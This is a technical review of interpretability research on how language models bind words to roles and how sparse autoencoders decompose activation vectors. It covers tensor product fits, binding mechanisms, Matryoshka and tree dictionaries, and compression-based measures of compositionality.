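A language model has no single vector that obviously represents a sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the full stop's vector might, since the full stop is the first token that can draw on every word in the sentence. They took full-stop vectors from five layers in each of seven models, including Gemma-3-27b, Llama-3.1-8b and GPT-OSS-20b, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding text word for word. The decoder correctly reconstructed all the simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet", and typically more than 85 percent of noun lists and more than half of the sentences with more varied syntax.

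The formula's vectors worked just as well in this decoder for simple sentences and almost as well for lists. For the varied sentences, bidirectional roles fitted much better than roles based on grammar, such as "adjective of the subject". McCoy and colleagues suspected that this was because they had trained their decoder to produce words in order. They trained new decoders to output grammatical trees, and bidirectional roles still fitted better. In these models the full stop seems to record mainly the order of the words.

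The decoder also did better with the fitted vectors than with the real ones it had been trained on. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, it reconstructed 96 percent of the varied sentences from the fitted vectors and 71 percent from the model's own. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors have a tensor product structure obscured by noise, and that the formula recovers it. This is plausible, because the decoder could hardly have learned to use a structure that was absent from its training vectors. But the comparison favours the formula, which receives the correct words and positions as input, whereas the language model has to preserve them through many layers.

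These experiments show that a separate decoder can use the structure, but they don't establish whether the language model does. McCoy and colleagues therefore examined GPT-OSS's own answers on six tasks. The model solved arithmetic problems and syllogisms, predicted the output of short Python programs, and rewrote sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. Its accuracy was 76 percent on syllogisms, 94 percent on passives and above 96 percent on the rest. They then replaced the model's vectors for the problem at every layer, keeping only those for the wording common to all problems, and let the model answer from the replacements.

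The best results came from assuming that each token's vector describes that token and all earlier ones, and that every role combines two positions. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" then contains "spy" in the role "subject noun as seen from the verb", with similar entries for "The" and for "helped" itself. With these roles, GPT-OSS was almost as accurate as with its own vectors, and the largest gap was 2.36 percent, in arithmetic. Roles based on word order alone did worse on all six tasks, as did the assumption that each token's vector describes only that token. So the vectors at full stops may mainly encode linear order, while those at other tokens encode grammar.

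### Editing a part and predicting a new pairing

If a representation is a sum of pairings, it should be possible to replace one pairing without changing the others. To change the list Q M Z into Q M U, McCoy and colleagues took the network's vector for Q M Z, subtracted the formula's vector for "Z in third place" and added its vector for "U in third place". In the small networks, these edits almost always produced the intended output.

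In GPT-OSS, 31 kinds of edit succeeded 90.3 percent of the time on average. One kind replaced a number in an arithmetic problem. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the model's answer from −14 to −34. These edits worked in 97.8 percent of cases. Other edits kept the filler and changed its role. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject, so that the model answered as if the economists rather than the tourists were polite, succeeded 98 percent of the time. Moving a whole relative clause, which requires many changes at once and can turn a singular verb into a plural one, succeeded 95.8 percent of the time.

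The edits also showed where GPT-OSS stores information about words and their roles. Changing only a word's own vector was almost enough to replace it with another word, but moving a word to a new role also required changing the vectors of other tokens. Another experiment tested whether the edits only changed a word's position in the word order. Edits that followed the sentence's grammar worked well, while edits that followed word order but broke the grammar mostly failed.

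These results do not rule out a separate, unrelated vector for every pairing. For the noun lists, McCoy and colleagues used filler vectors with 300 dimensions for a vocabulary of 300 nouns. That is enough dimensions for each noun to have its own axis, so W can map each noun in each position to any vector. The good fit shows that the representation is a sum of vectors, one for each pairing, which is linear factorization with concepts such as "pepper in second place". But it does not show that the vectors for pepper in second place and pepper in fourth place have anything in common. The edits do not show this either, because subtracting one vector and adding another would work just as well if the vectors were unrelated.

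McCoy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and address it by withholding some pairings when they fit the formula. For instance, the fitting data omit C in third place but include C in other places and other letters in third place. If the network built its pairings from reusable parts, the formula should predict the missing one. If every pairing had an unrelated vector, the formula could at best place the letters from familiar pairings and arrange the others at random. With *n* withheld pairings in a list, a random arrangement has a one in *n*! chance of being right, or one in six for three pairings.

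The formula did clearly better than the baseline on lists with several withheld pairings for every small network except the transformer trained to interleave letters, though results for some of the others varied a good deal between runs. It also did much better on the full stops of all seven language models and on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. When McCoy and colleagues applied the method to artificial codes they had built, it predicted new pairings for the codes with reusable parts and failed for those without. These results are the best evidence that networks bind fillers to roles systematically. Beating the baseline means that pairings share some structure, though a network could still treat some pairings as special cases.

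The networks were trained on all the pairings, but the formula was fitted to only some of them. The test therefore measures systematic representation rather than systematic behaviour, and a network can have one without the other. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever the subject often made errors when it appeared as the object.

McCoy and colleagues interpret their results as support for Smolensky's 1988 position, which lies between Fodor and Pylyshyn's view and the connectionist hope of doing without symbols. He argued that networks approach symbolic systems in the limit but never fully become them. Edits that work nine times out of ten fit this description well. But a short symbolic program could solve all the tasks perfectly, so they may show networks at their most symbolic.

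DISCOVER also does not explain how a network computes vectors with this structure. Most networks have no component that calculates a tensor product. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing the structure of a feather rather than how it grows.

### One account of several interpretability methods

If activation vectors are tensor products, researchers should be able to derive the tools they use to study them. Zhang and McCoy tried this with four tools. They fitted the tensor product formula to their recurrent digit networks and to six language and embedding models that read sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". For the digit networks, the fitted vectors explained 94 percent of the variation in the real ones and gave the right output 99.97 percent of the time. The fitted vectors explained more than 90 percent of the variation in the embedding models and more than 60 percent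 in the language models.

The analogies between digit sequences follow directly, because subtracting one sequence's vector from another's cancels the pairings that the two sequences share. Zhang and McCoy calculated the remaining differences from the formula and solved the analogies at least as well as with differences between real vectors.

On this account, a linear probe performs unbinding. One approximately reverses W to recover the matrix, multiplies it by a role's unbinding vector, and compares the result with each filler vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single probe that needs no training of its own. In two of the three types of recurrent network, probes built this way were about as accurate as trained ones and failed at the same positions. Reversing W takes some care because the matrix usually has many more entries than the activation vector. Zhang and McCoy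 have no principled explanation of why the reversal works as well as it does.

The same procedure yields a sparse autoencoder with one latent, or dictionary entry, for each pairing, such as "actor as subject". These autoencoders explained 96 percent of the variation on average, slightly less than trained ones did. This result does not show whether trained autoencoders also learn such compound latents, because Zhang and McCoy specified the pairings in advance.

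The last tool, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. Zhang and McCoy used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". Swapping in the activation from a sentence about an actor should change the answer to "actor". They computed the actor sentence's activation by replacing one pairing in the linguist sentence, without running the model on the actor sentence. The effects of the real and computed patches had a correlation of at least 0.9998 across layers and token positions in three language models.

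One fitted formula accounts for an impressive range of results, but most of them would also follow from a sum of unrelated pairing vectors. Patches, like analogies, need only additivity. The formulas for the digit tasks had 64 filler dimensions for 20 digits, so they also had room for an arbitrary vector for every pairing. The claim that probes for subject and object draw on the same filler vectors depends on a test that withholds pairings. Zhang and McCoy report that their formula passes such a test, in an experiment they call exploratory.

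### Binding people to pies

The methods above look for whole structures inside single vectors. A transformer can also spread a structure over several tokens and use attention to connect them. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model has to bind each person to a food and then find the person bound to pie.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe two possible mechanisms for binding parts to roles, and compare both to programming tools. A token could carry a pointer, which gives the position of another token, or two tokens could carry matching identifiers, like database records that share a customer number. Feng and Steinhardt found signs of identifiers in 2023. When they used a particular matrix to extract one component from each token's vector, tokens that belonged together had similar components. The identifiers may be arbitrary, as customer numbers are, so a search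 for directions with a fixed meaning could miss them.

Later studies mostly concluded that language models retrieve bound items by position. The word "pie" leads the model to the second clause, and it takes the person from there. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) shows that this holds only for short lists and distinguishes positional retrieval from two alternatives. In a lexical mechanism, the model looks for the clause that contains the word in the question. In a reflexive mechanism, the model follows a pointer it has already computed directly to the answer word.

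To tell the three possibilities apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two texts and copied the last token's vector from the first run into the second. In the first text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. In the second, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. If the copied vector encodes "second clause", the model should answer "jam" in the second run. If it encodes "the clause with Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it points to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the vector has no effect, the answer should remain "tea".

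With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers in Gemma-2-2b, the main model tested, and many of the remaining errors were items from nearby clauses. There the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. The lexical mechanism dominated when the answer came last in its clause, and the reflexive one when it came first.

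This division of labour arises because a token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "tea" can include information about Tim, but the vector for "Tim" cannot include information about tea. Searching for a token whose vector contains information about tea would therefore never find "Tim", so the model needs a pointer to him instead.

A copied pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from a copied answer, "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an answer, "cod", that did not occur in the receiving text. Copying the vector at the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", as expected if the vector held a pointer with nothing to point to. The model answered "cod" when the vector was copied one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word.

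Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts how strongly the model favours each possible answer. Position contributes a bell curve centred on one clause, and the curve is wider when that clause is in the middle of the list. Each of the other two mechanisms adds a spike at a single clause. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the model's probabilities, the combined formula scored 0.95, while position alone, treated as exact, scored 0.44. That was worse than assigning equal probability to every clause, which scored 0.50. Treating position as exact caused much of the problem, since replacing the bell curve with a spike lowered the score to 0.85 even with all three mechanisms included.

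Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested two of these models on all ten tasks and found it in every task. A clause's position works like a role shared by everything in the clause, but the model can also use a filler to find its partner directly. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the clauses, the lexical mechanism weakened, and position became almost useless for clauses in the first half of the list, except the first one. They suggest this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

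## Recovering the parts with sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to name the parts in advance to fit a tensor product or a linear probe, but not to train a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each of another network's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers work out what each dictionary entry, called a latent, stands for by reading the texts that activate it most. They hope the latents are the parts from which the other network builds its representations.

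### How a sparse autoencoder works

An encoder computes how active each latent should be for an activation vector *x*, and a decoder adds up the latents' directions in those amounts:

*f* = ReLU(W*x* + *b*)

*x̂* = D*f* + *c*.

W and *b* are the encoder's weights and constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent can add its direction but never subtract it. The columns of D are the latents' directions, usually fixed at length 1, and *c* is a constant vector. The autoencoder usually has many more latents than *x* has entries, to allow for superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) includes a dictionary with 49,152 latents for the 768-entry vectors of GPT-2 small, an early language model.

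With so many directions, there are endless ways to write the same vector as a sum. Training looks for one with few active latents by minimizing

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the balance between them. The penalty adds up the activations because the number of active latents changes only in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. But the penalty also makes all the activations too small, so many newer designs replace it with a top-k rule, which keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A variant called BatchTopK applies the rule to a whole batch of vectors, so some vectors can use more than *k* latents and others fewer. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained have about 35 to 44 active latents per token.

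### Why sparsity favours compounds

Suppose a network represents a red triangle as *r* + *t*, where the vectors for red and triangle have length 1 and are at right angles. A dictionary with separate latents for red and triangle reconstructs this vector exactly, with two active latents and a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a single latent for red triangles, whose direction is (*r* + *t*)/√2, also reconstructs it exactly, but with one latent at an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. If only one latent could be active, the second dictionary would still reconstruct the vector exactly, while the first would lose either the colour or the shape.

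Compounds take up more of the dictionary than their parts. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary has six latents for three colours and three shapes, while a larger one has room for all nine combinations. Enlarging the dictionary can therefore turn a compositional description into a conjunctive one, even though the network has not changed. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, that in the extreme case an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and give no insight into the network.

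Merging independent concepts in this way is called feature composition. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from two other distortions, which occur when one concept implies another. In feature splitting, a general concept is split into special cases, so the dictionary has latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate in some cases. A latent for female names might be active on "Mary", "Jane" and "Sarah" but not on "Lily", because a separate Lily latent activates instead.

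Absorption, like composition, lets a sparse autoencoder use one fewer active latent. If the vector for "Lily" is the sum of a female-name direction and a direction specific to Lily, an accurate description needs two latents, but one latent that points along the sum can replace both. The female-name latent then stays inactive on "Lily", so anyone who looked only at that latent would wrongly conclude that the network does not treat Lily as a female name.

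A compound latent may reflect the network's own structure, or it may be a distortion caused by the sparsity rule. If a network binds fillers to roles, the dictionary needs latents for pairings such as "actor as subject". One way to investigate where a compound latent comes from is to check whether its direction is a sum of simpler directions.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues first compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one, which they call stitching. The reconstruction error should fall if a latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and rise if it duplicates something already there, because the same information then enters the sum twice. For GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary separated the two cases fairly well. The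 657 latents in the larger dictionary that fell below this threshold tended to improve the reconstruction. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete. Many of the larger dictionary's other latents were finer versions of latents in the smaller one, as splitting would predict. But some closely resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents.

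To take these apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent dictionary. It approximates each latent's direction as a sum of about four "meta-latents" from a dictionary of 2,304. These sums explain 55.47 percent of the variance in the directions. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that, like his surname, start with a capital E.

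The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. This is good evidence that many latents in a large dictionary combine latents that a small dictionary already has.

As a further check, a language model read the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and chose the matching latent from five candidates. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong candidates were random latents. Even a rough breakdown into "scientists" and "fame" would be enough to pick Einstein over four unrelated topics.

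The meta-latents leave about 44.5 percent of the variance unexplained. Four meta-latents may be too few, or 49,152 directions may be too little training data. Some of the remainder may also be specific to each latent, since something has to distinguish Einstein from other famous German scientists. The Einstein latent would then be partly a compound and partly a new concept. The percentage is an average over all the latents, so it does not show how much of the Einstein latent the meta-latents explain.

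The decomposition also describes only the geometry of the directions. Einstein's direction could lie near the direction for scientists because the two occur in similar texts. To show that GPT-2 uses the same component for Einstein as for other scientists, we would have to change that component and check the effect on the model's output.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to prevent these distortions during training. Their Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. For Gemma-2-2b, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation vector by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Training minimizes the sum of the errors,

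Σₘ ‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖²,

where *x̂*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents.

The "Lily" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the female-name latent is in the smallest dictionary, the Lily latent is only in the largest, and their underlying directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If the female-name latent activates on "Lily", the smallest dictionary misses only the part specific to Lily, and its squared error is 1. If that latent doesn't activate, the smallest dictionary misses both parts, and its squared error is 2. The largest dictionary can reconstruct the vector perfectly in both cases, so an ordinary sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't penalize the missing activation. Nested training does penalize it, because the loss also includes the smallest dictionary's error.

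Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 20 concepts arranged in a tree, where each concept could occur only if its parent did. An ordinary sparse autoencoder with exactly 20 latents still showed absorption, while the nested version recovered the concepts closely. So choosing the right dictionary size is not enough to prevent absorption.

One experiment on Gemma-2-2b compared nested dictionaries with ordinary BatchTopK ones at an average of 40 active latents per token. It measured absorption by checking how often latents for a word's first letter failed on words starting with that letter. The absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested dictionary and 0.49 for the ordinary one. The nested dictionary used one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary one split the same information across three. Deleting the nested dictionary's latents for one category also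 did less damage to the recognition of other categories.

The nested dictionary explained slightly less of the variance in the activation vectors than the ordinary one (70 percent compared with 72 percent) and took about 50 percent longer to train. Giving more weight to the error of the full dictionary improved the language model's predictions from the reconstructed vectors but brought back some of the absorption.

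Composition is harder to measure than absorption. Bussmann and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and that of its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, because compounds with a shared part overlap. In the earlier example, the latents for red triangles and red squares would have a cosine of 0.5, while separate latents for red, triangle and square would have cosines of 0. The nested dictionaries scored substantially lower on this measure. However, two directions can also be similar because the network represents related concepts in similar ways, so the measure does not isolate composition.

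They also trained meta-SAEs on both kinds of dictionary, each with a quarter as many meta-latents as the dictionary had latents. For the largest dictionaries, the meta-SAEs explained 55 percent of the variance in the ordinary directions and 42 percent in the nested ones, which suggests that the nested latents share fewer parts. The absolute figures, including the 55.47 percent for GPT-2, are harder to interpret, because a meta-SAE with so many meta-latents could explain some of the variance even if the directions had no meaningful parts in common.

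In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs and found that Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of eight measures. SAEBench shares authors with Bussmann and colleagues' study of these dictionaries, so it is not an independent check. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka dictionaries had no clear advantage in networks trained on chess and Othello, where the true properties of the board are known, and did slightly worse when many latents were active. They argue that these networks are so small that 150 active latents use up much of their capacity. That may explain the worse results with many active latents, but not the lack of an advantage with fewer.

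Karvonen and colleagues also report that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks. If a researcher has labelled examples of a concept, a linear probe is often better. Sparse autoencoders are most useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for.

### Keeping the latents that affect the output

The nested errors still reward latents only for reconstructing activation vectors. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add a selection step based on how much each latent affects the language model's next-word prediction. For each token, they multiply the latent's activation by the slope of the prediction error along the latent's direction. The size of the product estimates how much the error would change if the latent were removed. The estimate can be off because the slope may change as the activation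 is reduced to zero.

They rank the latents in the smallest dictionary by this score and keep the fewest that account for 90 percent of the total. For the next training run, they copy over and freeze the encoder weights of these latents and reset everything else. After seven such cycles on Gemma-2-2b, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two cycles. New dictionaries built around these 197 latents did better than ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries on several tests, particularly for absorption. These dictionaries also did better on RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while it still answers that people there speak French.

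A control experiment supports the selection method. When Martin-Linares and Ling froze random encoder weights instead, those latents became almost completely inactive during training, while the selected core stayed in use. But this does not show that separate training runs would produce the same 197 parts, because each run receives the core from the previous one. Also, only the core's encoder weights are frozen. Each latent's threshold and decoder direction can still change, so the same latent can behave differently in different dictionaries.

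The method takes a lot of compute because finding the core requires seven training runs, although later dictionaries can reuse the core with no more compute than usual. The results also depend on how many latents are active per token. Many latents carried over between cycles when 160 or 320 were active, but few did at much lower numbers, and training broke down at 640. In the final dictionaries, the score for how well a language model could describe the latents dropped sharply when few were active. The main comparison slightly favours the new method because core latents do not count towards the limit on active latents, but a second comparison that counted them showed similar trends.

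### Dictionaries with a tree inside

A Matryoshka dictionary encourages general latents to come first but does not record which specific latents belong under which general ones. Researchers had usually treated one latent as the parent of another if it was active whenever the other was. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can identify the wrong parent. It made a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was also weakly active on those words. It also made a latent with no clear meaning, active on 20 percent of all tokens, the parent of most latents that did have a clear meaning.

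Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They fit a linear probe to find the direction of the child's concept and require the decoder directions of both the parent and the child to align with that direction. The political latent fails this test because the direction for time words contributes little to the concept of a political party.

The Tree SAE builds a hierarchy into the dictionary. Every latent below the top level has one parent and can be active only when its parent is. As in a Matryoshka dictionary, the upper levels have to reconstruct the activation vector without the lower ones, which pushes a parent's direction towards what its children have in common. During training, the method periodically moves unused children to parents that are very active or reconstruct their inputs poorly.

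Cao and colleagues tested dictionaries of about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 small. Tree and Matryoshka dictionaries both did much better than an ordinary top-k dictionary on splitting and absorption. This gives some independent support to the results for Matryoshka dictionaries. The tree was slightly worse on composition, but it reconstructed the activation vectors more accurately and contained substantially more parent–child pairs that met both conditions. Cao and colleagues designed the standard for this last comparison alongside the method, so the result is stronger evidence that the tree works as intended than that its hierarchies match the network's own.

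The rigid structure leaves many latents unused, and some of the pairs in the tree are still unrelated. A tree also suits some concepts better than others. "Comma" fits under "punctuation", but "red triangle" belongs equally under "red" and "triangle", and a latent in the tree can have only one parent. When Bussmann and colleagues drew trees of latents from ordinary dictionaries, they found several plausible parents for some latents and kept only the closest parent for each to make the drawing readable.

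### Is there a unique set of smallest parts?

Leask and colleagues call a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its members can be divided further). Early work on sparse autoencoders suggested that a large enough dictionary might find such a set. The results from Leask and colleagues count against this, because small dictionaries miss information, and enlarging them recovers it but adds more compound parts. The researchers studied only two language models and did not include the largest dictionaries, and they are uncertain whether canonical parts exist.

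Whether a set of parts is unique depends on how we decide that two dictionaries contain the same part. Leask and colleagues compared decoder directions and found that 94 percent of the latents in a GPT-2 dictionary had a close match in another dictionary of the same size, which suggests that training is fairly consistent. But Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different latents.

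Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three ways to compare latents: by their decoder directions, by the inputs on which they are active, and by how removing them changes the network's output. They prove that the first two can disagree completely, even when both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly. Two latents can point the same way but never be active on the same input, as when one latent splits into two that are active in different contexts. Two latents can also be active on exactly the same inputs but point at right angles to each other. These might still affect the output in the same way, because later layers can map different directions to the same result.

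In practice, the measures may agree more often than the proof suggests. Among GPT-2 latents whose directions had a cosine above 0.5, Leask and colleagues found that similarity in direction explained 87 percent of the variation in how similarly the latents activated. The disagreement matters more for weaker matches, which include many of the cases where we would want to know whether a latent is new.

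Suvorikova and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a graded comparison. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of its dictionary's total squared activation, then distribute the weights of one dictionary's latents over the other's, preferring pairs that are active on the same inputs. If a latent in the first dictionary has split into two in the second, its weight is divided between them. If a more specific latent has absorbed 30 percent of a general latent's squared activation, then in the simplest case it receives 30 percent of the general latent's weight.

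For example, two dictionaries for a tiny language model trained on children's stories were trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each contained a latent that responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75 percent of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76 percent of the second latent's weight. This uneven match makes it unclear whether to call them the same part. Suvorikova and colleagues add that such percentages depend on the texts and settings used, and do not show that two latents have the same meaning or effect on the output.

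The differences between dictionaries were also spread unevenly across latents. In three larger models, the most active latents held about half of the squared activation and accounted for 16 to 29 percent of the measured difference between training runs. The least active latents held only about 10 percent of the squared activation but accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the difference. The most active latents therefore seem to be more reproducible across training runs than the long tail of less active ones.

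These results leave open whether a network has a definite set of smallest parts that sparse autoencoders distort, or whether there might be no single correct division into parts. Distortion can happen, because the artificial data with 20 concepts had a correct division and the ordinary method missed it. But even in a perfectly additive code, different sets of part vectors can produce the same activation vectors, so the activations alone do not determine the parts. Requiring sparsity rules out some of these sets, but it can also lead the autoencoder to learn compounds instead of their parts.

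Comparing more dictionaries is unlikely to decide between these possibilities, because the dictionaries are all learned from the same activation vectors. As with linear probes, editing the proposed parts would give better evidence. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. When they used single latents to recognize concepts in eight datasets, such as the sentiment of product reviews or the language of a text, the effect of dictionary size varied across them.

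## When training produces reusable parts

Training rewards a network for correct outputs, but a lookup table can also produce those, so something else has to favour reusable parts. One candidate is economy, because a description that reuses parts is shorter than one that lists every case.

### Parts as compression

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program for them is much shorter than the digits themselves. In *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) use this idea to measure how compositional a representation is. They take the activation vectors *Z* that a network produces for many inputs. They assume that the shortest program for *Z* first writes a "sentence" of discrete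 symbols for each vector, then applies a rule that turns sentences into vectors, and finally corrects the remaining errors. The sentences use whatever symbols make the whole program shortest, so they need not resemble English.

If *W* stands for the sentences, the score is

C(*Z*) = K(*Z*) / K(*Z*|*W*).

The numerator is the length of the whole program, and the denominator is the length of the rule and the corrections. Suppose the sentences take 1,000 bits and the rule and the corrections take 100 bits each. The score is 1,200/200 = 6. If the rule were instead a lookup table of 4,900 bits, the score would be 6,000/5,000 = 1.2, close to the minimum of 1.

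The length of the rule depends on whether words keep their meaning from one sentence to the next. A lookup table needs an entry for every possible sentence, but if a sentence's vector is its word vectors placed end to end, the rule needs only one entry per word. A representation that hardly varies also scores low, despite its simple rule, because there is little to describe.

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, and Elmoznino and colleagues calculated or estimated scores only where they already knew the sentences. The definition also leaves open when training produces a compositional representation.

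Experiments on emergent languages, which networks invent to communicate, show that success at a task is not enough to produce reusable parts. A speaker network sees an object with properties such as colour, size and shape, and sends a string of symbols to a listener network, which has to identify the object. The two usually learn to communicate, but they often use a conjunctive code, with an arbitrary string for each object. Li and Bowling (2019) and Ren and colleagues (2020) got more compositional languages from iterated learning, which periodically resets the networks and trains them on examples of the previous generation's language. The usual explanation is that a regular language is easier to relearn from examples, so its regularities survive the resets.

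Elmoznino and colleagues repeated this comparison with their own measure. They trained a network to predict objects from strings and used its total prediction error as it worked through the data to measure the length of the language's description, so a language that was easy to learn had a short description. Languages from ordinary training scored 1, meaning the pairing of strings and objects was entirely arbitrary. Languages from iterated learning scored higher. The game was the same in both conditions, so the need to relearn the language seems to have caused the higher scores.

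In *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, a later paper, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) apply compression to the data instead of the representation. They use computer programs as an example. Suppose two programs each contain the same 100-character block of code once. Turning the block into a reusable function takes 110 characters for the definition and 10 for each use. For one program, this replaces 100 characters with 120. For both, it replaces 200 with 130, so the function is worth defining only when the two programs are compressed together.

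Let *m*ₐ and *m*ᵦ be the best models of two pieces of data, and *m* the best model of both together. A model is the reusable part of the shortest description, like the library of functions in a program. The amount of new compositional structure is K(*m*|*m*ₐ, *m*ᵦ), the length of the shortest program that produces the joint model from the two separate ones. It is near zero if the second piece only repeats patterns already in the first. It is also near zero if the pieces are unrelated, because the joint model is then just the two separate models side by side.

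To test the definition, Elmoznino and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find strings of 128 symbols with high compositional scores at several scales. For comparison, they ran the same search with a reward for the total amount of structure. The strings with high compositional scores had more deeply nested patterns than the comparison strings but took fewer and shorter rules to describe. The reward partly measured these properties, so the result mainly confirms that the definition picks out the intended kind of structure. The scores also depend on how one divides the object into pieces, and choosing the right division is an open problem. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that networks might learn more reusable representations if their training data were ordered to keep revealing new shared structure, but they have not tested this.

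### What a fixed representation can generalize

Even a network that starts with the right parts may use them incorrectly. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) study this problem in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* using kernel models, which keep the representation fixed and train only a linear readout. A kernel model's output for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that similarity depends only on how many parts two inputs share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

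For inputs with two parts, this assumption leads quickly to a strong restriction. A combination that never occurred in training shares at most one part with any training example. Let *k*₀ be the similarity of inputs that share nothing and *k*₁ the similarity of inputs that share one part. Each training example then contributes its weight times *k*₀, plus its weight times (*k*₁ − *k*₀) if it shares the first part or the second. Summing over all the examples gives

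*f*(*x*, *y*) = *f*₁(*x*) + *f*₂(*y*),

where the constant can go into either term. For a familiar pair there is a third term, *f*₁₂(*x*, *y*), which lets the model learn any training set. With more than two parts, the model can also add values for smaller combinations that occurred in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this property conjunction-wise additivity.

This restriction permits tasks such as addition. Suppose each symbol stands for a number from −4 to 4, and training includes every pair that contains the symbol for 0. The model can learn from 2 + 0 = 2 that the first symbol contributes 2, and from 0 + 3 = 3 that the second contributes 3. It can then add these values to answer 2 + 3, a pair that was not in its training data.

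A model whose output for a new pair is the sum of one value for each item cannot solve transitive equivalence. Let A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another. From the training pairs A = B and B = C, the model should infer that A = C. For new pairs, it should answer "same" for AC and DF but "different" for AF and DC. However, the outputs for AC and DF have the same total as those for AF and DC, because both totals add *f*₁(A), *f*₁(D), *f*₂(C) and *f*₂(F). This leads to the same contradiction as in Olah's example of black circles and white triangles. The model can still solve ordering tasks. If A ranks above B and B above C, it can give each item its rank in first position and minus its rank in second position, so that a positive sum means the first item ranks higher.

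A permitted task can still go wrong. Gradient descent tends to spread weight over every feature that helps with the training data, including features for whole pairs. Part of the answer to 2 + 0 then depends on the pair itself, and that part is missing for a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. In the addition task, the model's answers to new pairs are the correct sums multiplied by

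*pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*),

where *p* is the number of symbols that training pairs with every other symbol, and *S* is the share of the representation that encodes each single part. If each part has a share of 0.4 and the pair has the remaining 0.2, training only on pairs with 0 gives a factor of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The answer to 2 + 3 is then 3.3. With four such symbols the factor rises to 0.89 and the answer to 4.4. The leak disappears only if the representation has no features for whole pairs.

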